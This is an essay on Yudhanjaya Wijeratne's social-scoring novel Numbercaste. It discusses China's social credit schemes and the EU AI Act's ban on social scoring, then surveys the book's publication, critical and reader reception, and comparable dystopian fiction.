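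People in China have good reason to fear state data collection, and the police can watch or detain them without giving them a score. An essay on Verfassungsblog warns against treating social credit as a stand-in for everything the Chinese government does with new technology, and mentions invasive data collection, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and reports from Xinjiang.

### Is a Number inevitable?

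In 2017 Wijeratne didn't think China would export its social credit system. He told Lanka Comic Con that "China will stick to China" and that he was more worried about what the United States might come up with. He thought Facebook and Amazon were the most likely to build such a system, followed by rating agencies such as Experian and Moody's, whose bad ratings could already hurt a country's economy or bankrupt an airline.

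The novel's premise wasn't far-fetched. A 2015 Facebook patent described how a lender could reject an applicant whose friends' average credit rating was poor. But neither Facebook nor Amazon has since released anything like the Number.

In the same interview he called the new social order "inevitable anyway", then said that things "could swing either way", depending on two defences. People could use social media more wisely, and governments could do as Europe was doing, with a strong right to be forgotten and laws against digital discrimination. The first defence looks weak against the Number, which also draws on bank and police records. A person who went quiet online would presumably lose influence, and therefore points.

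The legal defence is more promising, and Wijeratne's own theory helps to explain why. He told Platform that there will always be hierarchies in "narrow domains", because people have different capacities, and that markets then let those hierarchies expand. The European Union has tried to stop the expansion. Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to either of two things:

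- bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from
- bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour

The European Commission's original proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities. The final law also covers companies, which it would have to do to apply to NumberCorp. A nightclub that turned people away because of their bank balances and police records would be a clear example of what the law bans.

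Much scoring falls outside the ban. Lenders can still score borrowers, because the Act regulates AI credit scoring as high-risk but doesn't forbid it. A simple points ledger on fixed rules, like Rongcheng's, might not count as AI. And because the ban is on bad treatment, a company could present its scheme as a set of rewards. A court would then have to decide whether Wijeratne's poor man, who pays full price while the rich man ahead of him gets a discount, has been treated badly.

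Regulators have been able to impose fines for social scoring since August 2025, of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none had announced one by the end of that year. Data protection law, which is older, has had more effect so far. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, that it only supplied scores and left the decisions to banks. The court held that if a lender relies heavily on an automated score, producing the score is itself a decision under data protection law, and the person scored has rights against it. NumberCorp, which sells its Number to banks and employers, would surely have made the same argument as SCHUFA.

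All this counts against the idea that such a score is inevitable, though an untested ban in one part of the world can't disprove it. China is better evidence, because its government had a plan, a deadline and few of the legal obstacles that a Western company would face, and it still didn't produce a single national score. The press attacked Suining's scheme. The central bank never licensed Sesame or the other seven companies individually, and in 2017 one of its officials cited conflicts of interest. Instead, as DigiChina describes, they had to set up a joint company with an industry association that the bank oversees. Institutions with power over people's credit don't readily hand it to a newcomer, but in the novel Common overcomes this obstacle rather easily.

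Wijeratne's milder prediction, that scores made for one purpose will come to be used for others, has held up much better. American landlords and insurers were already using scores this way before he wrote the book. The United States, the country he was more worried about, had no federal equivalent of the EU's ban when that ban took effect.

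## Reception, and the book's place among novels about social scoring

Wijeratne first published *Numbercaste* himself through Amazon, one of the two companies he thought most likely to build something like the Number. He designed the cover, studied the bestsellers in his genre, and uploaded the book in June 2017. It went on sale in July, and Big Sky Library's bibliography dates the paperback to 26 July. According to his web page, he knew of no publisher in Sri Lanka that would take science fiction, and he knew nothing about agents. He also liked the idea of doing without them, and told Lanka Comic Con that with digital books "the gatekeepers start vanishing".

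*Numbercaste* briefly reached first place on Amazon's hard science fiction list. It may have stayed there for only a very short time, since Wijeratne had said of an earlier story that Amazon updated its rankings every hour. Shenoy reported that the novel also won the hard science fiction category of the 2017 Virtual FantasyCon awards.

In February 2018, Business Standard's *Lankan author Wijeratne to come out with Commonwealth empire trilogy* (2018) reported that HarperCollins India had acquired *Numbercaste* along with three new novels about a world in which the British Empire never fell. The publisher planned to release *Numbercaste* and the first of the new novels that November, and by late December Indian readers were reviewing the HarperCollins edition on Goodreads. The production company Endemol Shine later optioned the film rights. No film seems to have followed, and Wijeratne has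 called the option "very much a footnote in the vast world of Indian media".

### What reviewers argued

Smriti Daniel, who interviewed Wijeratne for The Sunday Times in August 2017, called the book "a staggeringly ambitious novel", as much about the present as the future. She praised its range, from new technology to political movements, but didn't discuss the characters or the prose.

Rohan Samarajiva's review is the most closely argued of the early reviews, but also the least independent. He founded LIRNEasia, the think tank where Wijeratne worked, and Wijeratne later told Platform that the two were writing a book on big data together. When The Daily Star in Bangladesh ran the review, it mentioned LIRNEasia in its note on Samarajiva but did not say that Wijeratne worked there.

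Samarajiva had a friend at the London School of Economics who taught the social side of information technology and disliked the science fiction he recommended. She found the plots mostly formulaic quests and the characters two-dimensional, and he took her to mean that it was a male genre. In The Sunday Times he offers *Numbercaste* as an answer. He says that nobody in it is searching for anything, "except perhaps a moral compass or two", and that it could help her students understand social media, fake news and decisions made by algorithms. The book only partly answers her objection, because most of its characters are men. Samarajiva admits this and defends it by saying that writers should write what they know.

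He also hoped that the book would begin a South Asian science fiction that was not confined to "the quaint and the exotic". Little such fiction existed, and the one notable exception he named was Amitav Ghosh's *The Calcutta Chromosome*. Wijeratne told Shenoy that looking for science fiction in Sri Lanka was like looking for El Dorado, and he could list only three people besides himself who were writing it. Samarajiva added that the true test of a writer is the second novel.

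Shenoy found the book by chance online and was not disappointed. He ended his interview with a competition for a copy, which asked readers whether they would compromise on equality and transparency or on privacy and freedom of choice, and why. To the novel's credit, a reviewer could treat this as an open question.

The blogger at Blood and Porridge, a "relative luddite" who avoids most social media, approached *Numbercaste* with less enthusiasm. The blogger still thought the prose "spot on", with enough detail to establish a time and place without slowing the story, but wanted Common to be more human, perhaps with a weakness like Citizen Kane's that would spoil his success. The blogger also notes that near-future novels written before 2020 now look odd because nobody in them remembers Covid-19. *Numbercaste* luckily avoids this problem because its superbug has killed so many people that the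 characters might well have stopped talking about an earlier disease.

### What readers complained about

On Goodreads, 215 people have rated the novel. About two thirds gave it four or five stars, and 12% gave it one or two. The early ratings are probably inflated, because Wijeratne had built a mailing list of about a thousand science fiction fans and told The Sunday Times that they wrote the first reviews on Amazon. Some of them presumably rated it on Goodreads too.

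The unfavourable reviews tend to be more specific. Kartik found the characters unconvincing for more than half the book and regretted that the minor ones were an afterthought, because their combined stories could have made the world immersive. Eshana Ranasinghe thought Udo was boring and condescending and the plot was mostly "banal details about how NumberCorp was run". She enjoyed only the biography of Common near the end. Julie, writing in 2024, complained that the book explains in detail what the Number is "again and again", each time as if the explanation were new.

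Nearly every reviewer who mentions the editing says the book needed more of it. One noticed that Liu Heng's name sometimes appears as "Lui", and another found "indicted" where Wijeratne meant "inducted". Another said the book felt like a third or fourth draft that had needed an honest editor, though Wijeratne says there were five drafts. The complaints continued for years after the HarperCollins deal, but reviewers seldom mention which edition they read, so it is hard to tell how much the publisher fixed.

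Readers disagree about the ending. Thamara Kandabada expected a "Big Finish" and felt underwhelmed, then decided that a man simply recording what happened doesn't owe anybody one. Another reader found no climax, while a third says the epilogue contains "the biggest bombshell of all". Julie may have the explanation, which is that the climax comes only in the last several pages. Those pages follow Common's biography, and some readers had probably stopped expecting anything by then.

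A reader used to hard science fiction wanted more on how the system was built, a fair request, since the book once led the hard science fiction list. The best defence is that Udo's readers already live with the Number, so he has no more reason to explain it than a journalist today has to explain how mobile phones work. The blogger Camestros Felapton, whom Wijeratne quotes on his site, said the novel "feels like a historical artefact from a future that could be". One Goodreads reviewer admired the way Udo introduces people as a newspaper would, through where and why he meets them, but found that his distance made some of their actions confusing.

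This explains the missing technology and perhaps the thin minor characters. But it makes the repetition harder to excuse, because people who have lived under the Number for years don't need to be told several times what it is.

Julie also objected that the novel holds up Elon Musk as a genius and philanthropist. Udo fell for one visionary founder and might easily admire another, but he is supposed to be looking back with regret, and it would be odd if his doubts about Common didn't extend to the rest of Silicon Valley. The use of real names bothered some readers from the start. Peter Ryan, who otherwise recommended the book strongly, wrote in January 2018 that the constant appearances of Google, Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk were distracting.

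A surprising recommendation on the page comes from Shannon Clark, who works in technology and was advising an entrepreneur planning a secure identity start-up. Clark told him to read *Numbercaste* because it explored the entrepreneur's ideas better than any non-fiction. In the novel, Common gets started with a secure identity scheme, so the entrepreneur could have taken the book as a warning or as a model for his business.

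### A reading from 2026

Finn reviewed the novel in February 2026, after enjoying Wijeratne's later book *The Salvage Crew*. He felt it read more like prophecy the darker it got, and he thought Common and NumberCorp had "some remarkable similarities" to the investor Peter Thiel and Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded.

Finn compares NumberCorp to Palantir without spelling out the similarities. Palantir's software lets governments and companies combine separate records, much as NumberCorp does. But Palantir doesn't give every person a public score, and nightclubs don't use it to decide whom to let in. Finn's comparison is mainly about political power, since he believes that the leaders of the big technology companies are trying to undermine democracy in the United States and Europe. Readers who don't share that view will find Palantir a looser match. Wijeratne writes in his disclaimer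 that he didn't intend "a particularly prophetic vision of the future".

SF Encyclopedia makes a milder claim about foresight, crediting the novel with slightly anticipating the third season of the series *Westworld*, broadcast in 2020, in which a machine profiles and steers everyone. Doug, a Goodreads user, wondered whether the novel had inspired the series. Nothing else suggests that it did, and by then many people were writing about the fear of such machines.

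### Other fiction about scoring

Bradley liked the book very much and began his Goodreads review by noting that there are now enough social media dystopias "to fill a rather large subgenre". The table compares *Numbercaste* with six works that it resembles in different ways.

| Work | Who scores | What they score | Where the main character stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We*, Yevgeny Zamyatin (1924) | Nobody; the state issues numbers as names | Nothing, though it timetables everyone's day | D-503, a loyal engineer who starts to doubt |
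| *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, Cory Doctorow (2003) | Everyone, automatically | Esteem, which has replaced money | Julius, who loses nearly all of his |
| *Super Sad True Love Story*, Gary Shteyngart (2010) | Strangers with rating devices, and lenders | Looks, personality and credit | Lenny, with good credit and poor marks for looks |
| *The Circle*, Dave Eggers (2013) | An internet company | Its staff's work and online activity | Mae, a new employee who becomes a believer |
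| "Nosedive", an episode of *Black Mirror* (2016) | Everyone, after each encounter | How agreeable people are, out of five | Lacie, who tries to climb and crashes |
| *Numbercaste* (2017) | A company, NumberCorp | Influence, money and conduct | Udo, who helped to sell the score |
| *Analog/Virtual*, Lavanya Lakshminarayan (2020) | A company that governs a city | Productivity | Many people, at every level |

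Wijeratne lists *We* first among the book's influences and considers it more prophetic than much of the science fiction usually called prophetic. It is an odd influence for a story about ranking, because the numbers in *We* identify people but don't rank them. The narrators, Udo and D-503, have more in common, since both are insiders explaining themselves to strangers. D-503 is building a spaceship for the state and keeps a diary for the beings it will meet on other planets. Wijeratne doesn't say whether he took this approach from Zamyatin.

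Doctorow's score, called Whuffie, is closer to the Number. It rises and falls with what other people think of someone, and anyone can look it up. But Doctorow's society has abolished scarcity and death, so Julius is merely humiliated when he loses his Whuffie, whereas a person with a low Number can't get a job. Doctorow's characters also distinguish ordinary Whuffie from the "left-handed" kind, which is respect from people who share few of one's opinions. The Number doesn't seem to include this distinction. Giving left-handed respect extra weight in a score would help people whom their own circle doesn't already favour.

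His hero has the same first name as Common. This may be a coincidence, but Goodreads reviewers found references throughout *Numbercaste*, including a tower called Orthanc, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and four minor characters with surnames from the science fiction series *The Expanse*.

Shteyngart's New York is cruel, but its scores are separate. Posts in the street display the credit rankings of people walking past, while strangers in a bar rate one another's looks, and Lenny can do well on one scale and terribly on the other. The Number combines such ratings, so a low score in the bar might also prevent him from getting a loan.

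In "Nosedive", approval from people with high scores counts for more, much as links from highly ranked pages do in PageRank. Lacie needs a 4.5 rating to get a discount on an apartment, and a consultant tells her to win over people with high scores. The episode came out in October 2016, a month before Wijeratne finished his first draft, so it can't have given him the idea. It never introduces anyone who designed the system or profits from it, and Lacie's tormentors are other people who live under it. *Numbercaste* is almost entirely about the people who design such a system and profit from it.

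Eggers's *The Circle* had already told this kind of story from inside the company, and the company wins there too, since Mae betrays the founder who wants to stop it. Ashish, on Goodreads, thought *Numbercaste* was the better book. The clearest difference is how long each story runs. *The Circle* ends with the company about to control everything, and readers have to imagine the rest. Wijeratne follows NumberCorp from start-up to domination and then has Udo live comfortably with the result, which is harder to write because the company's victory has to become ordinary. Jens Hieber found the book creepy but "not gloomy or hopeless". Its characters still have careers and go to dinners, and those with good scores eat very well.

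### From below, and from South Asia

Udo can't tell us much about people with bad scores, because his job is to sell the Number and his own score is high. Lakshminarayan's book, later republished as *The Ten Percent Thief*, focuses on them. Bell Corp runs Apex City, built on the crater where Bangalore stood, and ranks residents by productivity along a bell curve. The top 20% get the best technology, the middle 70% get some, and the bottom 10% are exiled behind an electric shield, where they live in poverty without the technology. Because the ranking is relative, a tenth of the city is always at the bottom, however hard everybody works.

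She tells this in 20 linked stories from different points of view. In *Ian Mond Reviews Analog/Virtual*, Mond argues that this suits readers who want to understand how a society works, because they hear from the oppressed, the privileged, and people in between. In one story, a woman has fallen behind, and the company gradually moves her into life without technology while tempting her with the thought that she might still recover. In another, a woman searches for her sister among the exiles while leading a tour for rich children and repeating the official propaganda.

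This is roughly what Wijeratne attempted in his abandoned draft with the engineer and the homeless man, and it would have answered Kartik's complaint about the minor characters. But it has a drawback, since Andrew M. Butler, recommending the book on Five Books, notes that it has no Winston Smith or D-503 to root for, so readers must adjust their allegiances every few pages. In *Numbercaste*, by contrast, Udo, whatever Ranasinghe thinks of him, stays long enough for readers to watch him get used to things.

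Lakshminarayan also writes a rebellion, and nobody in *Numbercaste* manages anything comparable. The rebellion starts when a thief steals a bioengineered bud from the privileged side and plants it among the exiles, where it quickly grows into a jacaranda tree.

Like Wijeratne, the novelist Vauhini Vara was a technology reporter before she turned to fiction. She told Angwin about her character King Rao, who is born on a coconut grove in the south of India, moves to the United States in the 1970s and starts a technology company. Wijeratne's novel draws its test subjects, rather than its founder, from South Asia.

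Samarajiva welcomed *Numbercaste* as the beginning of South Asian science fiction, although much of the book is set in California. Samarajiva explained that Wijeratne writes about people whose roots are in the region but whose ambitions aren't confined to it. The Sri Lankan episode is a better argument for calling the book South Asian, because none of the other six works in the table shows a company from a rich country testing its product on a poorer one.
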